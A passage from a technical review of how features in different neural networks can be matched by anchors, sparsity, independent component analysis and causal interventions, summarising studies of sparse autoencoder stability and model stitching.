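An error of 0.0099 is still coarse, since on average about 400 of the 40,504 captions in the test set rank ahead of the right one. Adding true pairs to the combined method reduced the error further, as one would expect if the overall geometry determines the rough alignment but leaves many similar captions hard to tell apart.

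In some domains, a wrong alignment fits the geometry better than the correct one. On radiology images and their captions, the combined method had an error of 0.51, no better than chance, while a rotation fitted to all the training pairs reached 0.15. On molecules and their descriptions, the errors were 0.52 and 0.06. Yin and colleagues found that the unpaired criterion scored the wrong maps higher than the ones fitted to true pairs, so a better search would not have helped. This is a different problem from a tie, and solving it required pairs.

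Known pairs are also useful for checking an alignment. Schnaus and colleagues note that the usual measures of whether two spaces are similar enough to align require matched samples. Yin and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by comparing each alignment with the matches suggested by other pairs of models. Their method worked well at separating good alignments from bad ones on their main dataset, but a cutoff chosen there wrongly flagged 13 of 20 successful alignments on another dataset. A researcher with even a few known pairs can withhold some and test the alignment on them.

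### Do anchors assume the answer?

One objection is that using anchors means assuming the matches the researcher set out to find. This is correct for n equidistant items, where the researcher must supply n − 1 pairs to learn the last one. But two anchors determine the matches for the other five days on the weekday ring, and for the other 510 items on the 512-item ring. The objection therefore matters less when each anchor determines more of the other matches.

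The objection also applies when the anchors come from the similarities themselves. A researcher could guess a partner for Monday, complete the matching and keep the guess with the best score, but all seven guesses would score the same. Guessed anchors can speed up a search, as the matched cluster centres do in GeoWarP, but they can't break an exact tie. A known anchor can break the tie because it adds evidence, which makes premise 1 false but doesn't affect premise 2.

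A wrong anchor can be worse than none. If someone anchors Monday to Tuesday's place, two matchings still fit perfectly, and both are wrong. With more anchors than the smallest base requires, a researcher can check whether the distances between them agree in the two systems. This check misses some mistakes, because the distances still agree if every anchor is shifted by one day. Fraiman and Nisenzon cite work showing that exact recovery in random graphs is still possible with some wrong seeds if a constant fraction are right.

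Anchors are easy to confuse with other evidence from outside the similarity matrices:

| Evidence | What it provides | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | The correct partner of one item | Someone has independent evidence for that pair |
| Shared inputs | Matched stimuli, but not matched features | Both systems can process the same stimuli |
| Shared outputs | Matched responses, such as the same word | The response means the same in both systems |
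| Human labels | A name for an item in each system | People apply the names accurately and consistently |

Yin and colleagues used shared inputs within each medium but had no anchors between images and texts. A photograph and its caption can serve as an anchor even though the two models receive different inputs, because someone has established that they belong together. Human labels can also provide anchors, but only if they are specific enough. If people label both mouse and vole "small rodent", the labels don't break the tie. With shared inputs and outputs, features can also be identified by what activates them and what they affect (see *Breaking ties with causal role*).

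### The ungrounded alignment problem

Sometimes none of this evidence is available. Pickett, Nain and colleagues asked in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2025) how a designer could build knowledge of specific concepts into a system without knowing how its sensors will represent the world. For example, a designer might want a robot to recognise rubbish, whatever sensors it has.

In a simple test with letters, a network received two million unlabeled images of handwritten letters in the order of English text, with the pixels scrambled the same way in every image. It also had a table of how often each letter follows any given letter in English. The network learned to sort the images into 26 classes so that its classification of each image agreed with what the table predicted from the previous image.

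The network classified 82.1% of new letter images correctly, almost the same as the 82.3% for an identical network trained with labels. It also recognised the made-up word "fnord" with 99.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When photographs of objects replaced the letters, accuracy on single images was about 23%, compared with 33% for the network trained with labels and 4% for guessing.

Networks that used only the frequencies of single letters classified about 4% of the images correctly, close to chance. In the text used, *l* and *h* are almost equally common, so exchanging them hardly changes the score. The frequencies of letter pairs break this tie, because *h* often follows *t* and *l* rarely does.

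Most single runs still got stuck at a poor solution, so Pickett and colleagues started 64 networks and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Training with labels also led to a low loss, which suggests that the failed runs missed a better solution and that the letter pairs were not ambiguous.

The method works because the pattern of English letter pairs is irregular. If the images instead showed the days of the week in order, over and over, the order would rule out the reflections but not the seven rotations, and more data would not help identify which image is Monday.

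Pickett and colleagues consider a similar risk for the robot, which might learn to treat a dog as rubbish. They suspect that a large enough web of relations would prevent this, because a robot that made this mistake would find no sensible match for "leash" or "tail". This is plausible for concepts with distinctive relations, but they have not tested it. It also would not help with two concepts that have the same relations to everything else.

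## Breaking ties with sparsity

Sparsity, unlike a known pair, is evidence that a researcher can look for in each system separately. A code is sparse if each input activates only a few of many features. A rotation that mixes the features preserves the similarities between stimuli (see *Rotations leave feature directions open*) but usually changes how sparse the code is.

### One vector turned by 45 degrees

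Suppose a network has two features and an input activates only the first, which gives the activation vector (1, 0). A common measure of sparsity is the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 here. A lower sum means a sparser code. Turning the axes 45 degrees clockwise changes the vector's coordinates to (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, but the sum rises to 1.41. At an angle θ the sum is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which equals 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees. A researcher who minimises the sum therefore recovers the original axes, apart from their order and signs.

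Sparsity doesn't break the tie for a round Gaussian cloud. If the two coordinates are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, the average absolute value is 0.80 along every axis, so the sum of the two absolute values averages 1.60 at every angle. No other measure of sparsity would help, because the whole distribution is the same after any rotation.

Most data lie between these extremes. Suppose each of two features is independently active with probability p and has the value 1 or −1 when active. The average sums are

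$$\text{original axes: } 2p,\qquad \text{axes turned by 45 degrees: } \sqrt{2}\,p\,(2-p)$$

The original axes have the lower sum if p is below 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Above that value the turned axes win.

The earlier network with one neuron for size and another for brightness is the case p = 1, because every object has a value of 1 or −1 on both. Each object's sum is 2 on the original axes but only 1.41 on the mixed axes u and v, so minimising the sum would return u and v in both networks. The recovered features would match perfectly across the networks, even though each one mixes size with brightness.

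### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces sparsity with statistical independence. It assumes that the observed vector is x = As, where A is an unknown invertible matrix and the components of s, called sources, are independent. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) restates Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem that A can be recovered from the distribution of x, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds the requirement that no source is constant. By convention, researchers give every source a variance of 1, which leaves only the order and signs of the columns undetermined.

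The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Mixing non-Gaussian sources therefore makes the results detectably dependent. Gaussian sources are the exception because, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains, a vector of standard Gaussian sources has the same distribution after any rotation. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that one can confine this mixing to the Gaussian components. If ten of a hundred sources were Gaussian, the other ninety would thus still be identifiable.

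ICA recovers size and brightness, where sparsity fails. All four combinations are equally common, so the two properties are independent, and neither is Gaussian. The mixed neurons u and v are uncorrelated but not independent, because each is zero exactly when the other is not. If larger objects tended to be brighter, size and brightness would not be independent, and ICA would no longer be guaranteed to recover them.

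### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Language models seem to have more features than dimensions, so A has more columns than rows and no inverse. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparsity can still determine the features. In their setting, each observation is y = Aa, where the columns of A are the m dictionary elements and at most k entries of the code a are non-zero. They assume that:

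- two different codes with at most k active elements never produce the same observation (the spark condition), which is equivalent to any 2k columns of A being linearly independent
- the data contain enough varied examples of every combination of k elements
- any competing dictionary also has m elements and reproduces the data exactly with at most k active at a time

Under these conditions, every competing dictionary is the same as A up to the order and scale of its elements.

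For example, when k = 2, observations that use only elements 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that use only elements 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along element 1. Any other dictionary that fits the data with two active elements per observation must reproduce the same planes, and so the same lines.

For dictionaries of realistic size, the theorem assumes far more data than any experiment could collect. With random activation values, k + 1 examples of each combination of k active elements are enough. That is 135 examples for ten elements with two active, but more than 10¹⁸² for 16,384 elements with 64 active, a typical size for language models. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

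Later theorems relax the other conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and identifies the smallest set that explains the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries of different sizes. If the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough, a smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must use at least twice as many elements for at least one input.

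Real dictionaries reproduce activations only approximately. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two dictionaries with small reconstruction errors are nearly the same, up to order and sign, under two conditions. First, for any two inputs, the elements active on either one must all be nearly perpendicular to one another. Second, which elements are active, and how strongly, must vary enough across inputs. The difference between the dictionaries shrinks to zero as the reconstruction errors do.

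They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two equally accurate encoders can share the same dictionary but activate different elements on the same input. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, matched elements from separate runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of elements active on the same input overlapped by only 40%.

### The list has no order

Even a perfect sparsity criterion leaves the order and signs of d axes open. There are d! orders and 2<sup>d</sup> choices of sign, so the number of signed permutations is

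$$2^d\times d!$$

This gives 8 possible matchings for two axes and 48 for three. If activations can't be negative, axes can't be flipped, so only the d! orderings of the d axes remain, which is 2 for two axes and 6 for three. Sparsity thus reduces infinitely many rotations to a finite set of matchings, but it only identifies the features within each network and doesn't determine which feature in one corresponds to which in the other.

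If both networks process the same stimuli, a researcher can match their features by correlating the activations of every feature on one list with those of every feature on the other. A correlation near 1 indicates a match, and one near −1 indicates a match with the opposite sign. Because each possible pair has its own score, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for linear matching problems, finds the best overall match quickly.

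Without shared stimuli, the features on each list become the items of a new matching problem. Their similarities might be the angles between dictionary elements or how often two features are active together, and every automorphism of these similarities again produces a tie. Differences in how often features are active can break some ties. But if all features are independent and have the same distribution, reordering them doesn't change the distribution of activations, so all d! matchings fit unpaired activation data equally well. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reduces the ambiguity by training a dictionary whose features come in a set order, which should help most when the features differ clearly in importance.

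### How often features recur

If sparsity determines the features of a language model, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts should learn the same dictionary elements. These autoencoders share the model's coordinates, so researchers can compare the elements directly by cosine similarity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random seed. Each element has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the elements one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted an element as shared if both matchings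 gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the elements met these criteria. With nine seeds, about 35% of the elements in a typical run had no partner in any other run, and some of these were easy to interpret.

Several papers have since repeated the comparison with other designs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) measured the average similarity of matched elements instead of counting those above a cutoff. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each element reappears. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) looked for properties that predict which elements recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) varied the amount of data, while Peng and colleagues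 varied the dictionary size and the training text.

| Study | What varied | Model and number of elements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Seed | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Average similarity 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | GPT-2, 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs, 10% in at most 5% |
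| Lim and colleagues | Seed | Pythia-70m, 8,192 | 64% in all three runs |
| Peng and colleagues | Dictionary size | Two text embedding models, 4,096 | About 70% also in all five larger dictionaries |
| Peng and colleagues | Training text | Two text embedding models, 16,384 | 26–59% shared |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of data | Gemma-2-2B | Match with a 500-million-token run: 2% after 5 million tokens, 29% after 50 million |

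The percentages aren't directly comparable because the criteria differ. For example, Paulo and Belrose required encoders and decoders to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders. But all the percentages are far above chance. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of their dictionaries at random, none of its elements reached a similarity of 0.7 with the other dictionary. Principal axes, the usual alternative to a sparse dictionary, depended much more on the training text. Peng and colleagues found that a median of 1% of principal axes recurred across texts, and never more than 15%.

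Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched elements respond to the same text. The activations of matched elements had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In most cases, therefore, the elements matched by cosine similarity were real counterparts rather than just neighbouring directions.

Two different language models don't share coordinates, so the cosine similarity between their elements is meaningless. Researchers can instead correlate activations on the same text, or first fit a map between the models, as McCann did with a rotation between two copies of Pythia-70m. Lim and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that the feature spaces of sparse autoencoders recur across models, especially in the middle layers.

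### Why some features don't recur

One explanation is that several dictionaries fit the activations equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the elements that rarely recur still span nearly the same subspace in every run. The runs seem to produce different axes for the same region of the activation space.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show how this can happen. They built a dictionary with 80 elements in general directions and 20 in a single plane, then trained autoencoders on sums of eight elements. The 80 elements reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent, so these 20 elements violate the spark condition. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but they caution that it may not explain every unstable element in a real model.

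A dictionary with too many elements creates a similar ambiguity. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, dictionaries of 160 elements recovered 80 true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the dictionaries' similarity to each other was only 0.77 because the extra elements differed between runs.

Poor optimisation is another possible cause. Paulo and Belrose attribute the problem to the autoencoder's loss function, which has many local minima. In one simulation by Nelson and colleagues, a standard autoencoder reached a similarity of 0.61 between runs, whereas a version with a more powerful encoder and two-sided activations reached 0.999. The data determined the dictionary, so the differences between the standard autoencoder's runs must have come from the method.

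On Pythia-160M, the improved version reduced the reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.148, but the similarity between runs fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. Another possible explanation is that several dictionaries fit real activations about equally well, in which case a better fit would not make the runs more similar.

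Longer training partly separates the two explanations. Ghosh and colleagues found that far more elements matched after 50 million tokens than after 5 million, although the reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run. Too little training therefore explains part of the disagreement. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of elements that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%.

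Unstable elements also contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them worsened the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable elements to compensate for how rarely those are active. They then built new dictionaries from the elements that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much of the variance as ordinary ones. The unstable elements of an ordinary run are therefore largely replaceable, which is easier to explain if many dictionaries are nearly equally good.

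Feature splitting may explain why dictionaries of different sizes learn different features. If a tree and a pavement often appear together, a small dictionary can save space by using one element for both, while a larger one can separate them. Peng and colleagues followed an element for words that begin with "a". Medium-sized dictionaries partly replaced it with elements for "ab", "ap" and "as", but in the largest dictionaries the general element returned alongside the specific ones. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active elements per input, the general element no longer disappeared. The splitting therefore probably resulted from forcing the code to be too sparse. Splitting matters for two runs with the same dictionary size only if the runs split or merge different features.

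The assumption of sparsity may also be wrong for some features. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the share of dictionary elements that recurred fell from 64% with 64 active at a time to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. A possible explanation for the drop at 256 is that the spark condition then requires any 512 elements to be linearly independent, which is the most that 512-dimensional activations allow. Many elements in these dictionaries had also stopped responding, but even among those that still responded, only about 16% recurred.

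A trained model must nevertheless have some structure that sparse dictionaries can detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few dictionary elements recurred, although automatically generated descriptions of them could still score well. Recurrence is a stricter test than a plausible description, but it can't prove that the features are right, because minimising the sum in the size and brightness example would return the same mixed axes in every run.

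Near-duplicate elements don't seem to be a major cause of instability. Lim and colleagues found that elements in crowded parts of a dictionary recurred more often than others. A randomly chosen stable element was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. They had expected crowded elements to recur less often, since their directions might be easier to exchange. Near-duplicates are hard to distinguish by their similarities to other features, but their activations can still differ clearly.

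Frequency has a more predictable effect. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity between matched elements rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Sparsity therefore breaks ties most reliably for common features in a dictionary of suitable size, and least reliably for rare features and those that share a small subspace.

### Whether neurons have preferred axes

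Training might favour the axes given by a network's own neurons, in which case a researcher could match neurons directly instead of searching for sparse directions. The best evidence is that rotating the axes makes neurons match significantly worse in image classifiers, but only slightly worse in language models (see *Rotations leave feature directions open*).

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. They tested how well different measures distinguish pairs of vision models from the same family from pairs from different families, using 35 models. Models in a family share an architecture and type of training. The score, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread.

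| What the measure allows | Separation of families (d′) |
|---|---|
| Matching individual neurons | 3.59 |
| Any rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Any linear map | 2.09 |
| Comparing stimulus similarities only | 3.95 |

Matching neurons separated the families better than fitting a rotation did, which suggests that the axes carry information that a rotation removes. But comparing stimulus similarities, which rotations don't change, separated the families best. One can therefore tell the families apart without the neurons' axes, and the gap between 3.59 and 2.96 may partly reflect how the measures calculate similarity.

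A preferred axis also need not represent a single meaningful feature, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

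## Breaking ties with causal role

If neither known pairs nor sparsity settles a match, a researcher who can edit the networks can compare the features' causal roles, meaning what activates each feature and what changes downstream when it is edited. Mouse and vole have the same distances to every other animal, but switching off "mouse" in the text model might make the word "cheese" less likely, while switching off "vole" might not. This difference helps only if the researcher can recognise the same effect in the vision model.

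### Effects as a second matrix

To measure a feature's causal role, a researcher runs the network on an input, changes that feature and runs the later layers on the result. An ablation removes the feature, steering adds more of it, and an interchange gives it the value it had on a different input.

Let C<sub>ij</sub> be the average change in feature j when the researcher ablates feature i. Unlike D, the matrix C need not be symmetric, because i can affect j without j affecting i. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly defines an alignment as a mapping between two causal graphs that preserves the meaningful causal relations between their variables.

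If a matching must preserve both matrices, the only ties left are the relabellings that preserve both D and C (see *Exact symmetries and the number of tied matchings*). When an effect depends on two features at once, as in addition, C becomes a table with three indices, but the same rule applies.

### Adding modulo 7

Suppose two networks add numbers modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, so that 5 + 4 = 2. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a simple method that places each remainder x on a circle at the angle 2πqx/7, where the frequency q is a whole number from 1 to 6. Multiplying two points as complex numbers adds their angles, which gives the point for the sum.

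If q = 1 in both networks, the residues 0 to 6 lie in order around each circle. As on the weekday ring, 14 matchings preserve all distances. With arithmetic modulo 7, they are

$$\pi(x)=ax+b,\qquad a=1\text{ or }-1,\quad b=0,1,\dots,6$$

The researcher now sets the two inputs of a network to the points x and y and records where the result lands. A matching that preserves these effects must send sums to sums, so π(x + y) = π(x) + π(y). Substituting the formula gives

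$$a(x+y)+b=(ax+b)+(ay+b),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=2b\quad\text{and}\quad b=0$$

Two matchings remain, the identity and negation. Negation exchanges 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. It turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 5 + 4 = 2, which is also correct modulo 7.

Pairing 1 with 1 rules out negation and settles the match. Pairing any other nonzero residue with itself would work equally well, but pairing 0 with 0 doesn't help because both surviving matchings already do that.

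The distances alone leave 14 matchings, and the sums alone would leave six, x → ax for a = 1 to 6. Using both leaves two, because each rules out matchings that the other allows.

The result changes if the second network uses the frequency q = 2. Its circle then has the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Two matchings, x → 4x and x → 3x, preserve all distances and all sums, but both are wrong for every residue except 0. The true matching preserves the sums but not the distances, so a researcher who relied on geometry and internal effects would reject it in favour of a wrong matching that scores perfectly on both.

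### When effects repeat the geometry

The number of ties the effects break depends on what the network computes. The table covers two networks with q = 1 that were discussed earlier. Here we assume that they use their circles for different operations.

| Operation | Matchings left out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Find the item equally far from x and y | 14 |
| Move from x to x + 1 | 7 |
| Add x and y | 2 |
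| Multiply x and y | 1 |

The first operation breaks no ties because the distances already determine which item is equally far from x and y. Any relabelling that preserves the distances also preserves the answer. More generally, effects that depend only on D have all the symmetries of D, however many interventions the researcher makes.

Multiplication modulo 7 breaks every tie without a known pair. Negation does not preserve multiplication because it would turn 6 × 6 = 1 into 1 × 1 = 6, which is false. Internal effects can therefore identify every item if the computation is irregular enough.

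The months in Llama-3.1-8B may be such a case, because *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the model first adds them as ordinary numbers. Ordinary addition has no symmetry on the positive whole numbers, since 1 is the only one that isn't a sum of two of them. Interventions on these intermediate numbers could therefore identify January even if the months formed a perfect ring.

### Named inputs and outputs

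So far, the researcher has used only effects among unnamed internal items. In practice, both addition networks might read and write ordinary numerals. The researcher could then rule out negation by requiring the numeral 1 in one network to match the numeral 1 in the other. This breaks the tie with an anchor, the researcher's assumption that the numerals mean the same in both networks. Claims that causal role identifies a feature often depend on such anchors.

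*PLOT* (2026) uses shared outputs to match the variables of a simple algorithm to sites in a network that the algorithm might describe. The method changes each variable and each candidate site, and records the effects on the output as a list of numbers. These lists lie in a common space, so one can compare any variable directly with any site. Optimal transport then matches them, though two sites with the same list would still tie.

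Interchangeable hidden units produce ties even when every input and output has a name. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights always have the same activation, and ablating either one has the same effect on everything downstream. Swapping them preserves every similarity and every effect, so more data can't distinguish them. Reordering a whole hidden layer along with its weights also leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doesn't create a tie if each unit has a distinct role.

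*Optimal Lower Bounds for Symmetric Modular Circuits* (2026) studies the same kind of ambiguity in circuits built from gates that count modulo m. Some automorphisms of a circuit fix every input gate but exchange internal gates. The paper proves that merging the gates in each orbit of these automorphisms gives a circuit that computes the same function and is no larger. A researcher could similarly treat exact duplicates as one feature when matching.

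Duplicates also complicate interventions. If either of two duplicate units is enough to turn the output on, ablating one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses an example with two sufficient pathways. Two explanations tie for smallest, and a symmetry of the model swaps them, so no rule that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Intervening on single components does lead to a unique explanation in this example, but it would not determine which pathway corresponds to which in a second network with the same symmetry.

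### Several explanations of one network

Comparing causal roles is simplest when each network has a single causal description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks do, using ones small enough to check large numbers of candidate explanations. The main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

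They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that reproduce the network's output when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that implement it. To test a candidate mapping between the algorithm and neurons, they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 mappings with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

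The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

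These counts probably overstate the problem for feature matching. A circuit passes if it gives the right output on its own, so very different parts of a network can pass, including parts of different sizes that no relabelling could exchange. A full table of effects would rule out many of these alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that whether an explanation is unique depends on the questions asked. When some explanation answers them all exactly, removing questions can add exact explanations but cannot rule any out.

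Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls the network well enough. This view is reasonable for controlling one network, but less so for matching two, since the choice of explanation can change which features correspond. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Studies of larger models disagree about whether alternative circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The choice between circuits may make no practical difference if they are interchangeable, but otherwise the criterion is too weak to detect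 differences that matter.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that appeared to cause particular answers in three families of language models, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Proving that a match is unique is also harder than proving that it is ambiguous, because a second valid matching is enough to show ambiguity, while uniqueness requires excluding every alternative. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry for circuit size, where one example proves that a given size is sufficient, but proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out all the smaller ones.

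### How flexible the map can be

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often learn a change of coordinates before intervening. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that learns a rotation of the activations. After the rotation, a few coordinates should represent each variable of a proposed algorithm, and swapping their values between inputs should change the output as it would in the algorithm.

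Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the change of coordinates can be any invertible map, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the same task. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, the most important of which are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

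Under these assumptions, the activations still contain the whole input. A flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's result from them, then arrange the new coordinates so that an exchange produces an activation with the right output. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the perfect score provides no information about how the network computes.

Their experiments show that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order in which the names appear. Pythia models with random weights can't do this task, but non-linear maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in them. In a small network for a different task, non-linear maps exceeded 80% before the network was trained.

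One response is to allow only linear maps. These approached perfect accuracy only in the trained model, and their accuracy during training followed the model's performance more closely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. In their experiments, linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

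Méloux and colleagues describe another criticism of linear interventions, that they can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control. *Parasite Features* (2026) continues this line of work by studying causal abstractions that succeed through spurious pathways.

Another response is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed to generalise. This check is useful but incomplete, because the maps in their other experiments did generalise to unseen test data.

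The theorem is relevant when a researcher learns the features and the matching together. It doesn't apply directly when the features in both networks are already fixed and only need to be paired, because one-to-one matchings are a very restricted class of maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies the converse problem of which changes of representation keep a given causal abstraction valid. These changes correspond to the ties that remain when the causal description is the only constraint.

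### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter and measures how well the combined network performs. *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2025) compares two ways of fitting the adapter. Task-loss matching trains it to make the combined network classify correctly. Direct matching fits it so that its output is as close as possible to the receiving network's own activations for the same images.

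They trained ten copies each of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, then checked how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself and how often it identified the corresponding layer in another copy. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNet and 8.3% for the transformer. The table also includes centred kernel alignment, which compares stimulus similarities.

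| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching (distance) | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Centred kernel alignment | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. In one ResNet, an adapter could feed the output of the last of eight blocks back in after the first block with no visible loss of accuracy. But a detector trained on the normal activations at that point could perfectly distinguish them from the adapter's output. The adapter had produced unusual activations that still led to the right class, so the two layers could appear equivalent even though they did different things.

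Good performance after stitching is therefore weak evidence that two representations match. Poor performance is more informative, because it shows that even training on the task could not find a usable connection. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so it is unclear how large the problem is in other kinds of models.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) offers a more targeted test. The method learns a rotation for each network, swaps only the parts of the activations that affect a chosen behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected.

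### Training dictionaries to correspond

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things researchers may mean by a match. Translation means that one model's dictionary encodes an image's activations, and the other model's dictionary decodes that code into its own model's activations for the same image. Concept consistency means that corresponding dictionary elements are active on the same image in both models. A pair of dictionaries can succeed at one and fail at the other, much as a rotation can translate between two networks whose individual neurons don't match.

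Their benchmark, InterVenchA, scores both properties and includes interventions that test whether concepts found in one model carry over to another. They trained sparse autoencoders on three vision models, always for accurate reconstruction but with different additional objectives.

| Additional training goal | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
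| Translate paired images correctly | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Activate the same elements on paired images | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both paired goals | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Match distributions, no pairs | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Match distributions, with 1% paired images | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Matching both distributions without pairs gave no concept consistency, while pairing 1% of the images was enough for the highest score in the table. Dhimoila and colleagues attribute the failure to ambiguity, since many maps can produce the same distribution. But vec2vec aligned text models without pairs, so a poor search may also have contributed.

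An intervention can also appear to carry over when the activations for each image are translated incorrectly. When the only additional goal was to match the distributions of translated activations, the dictionaries scored 0.812 on an unlearning test but explained none of the variation between individual images.

People's judgements broadly agreed with the benchmark. Participants saw the images that most activated an element in one model and chose which of two image sets from another model matched them. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times higher for well-aligned dictionaries than for dictionaries without alignment training. The well-aligned dictionaries were trained to correspond, so the results don't show how often independently learned features have the same role.

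### Ablating independently learned features

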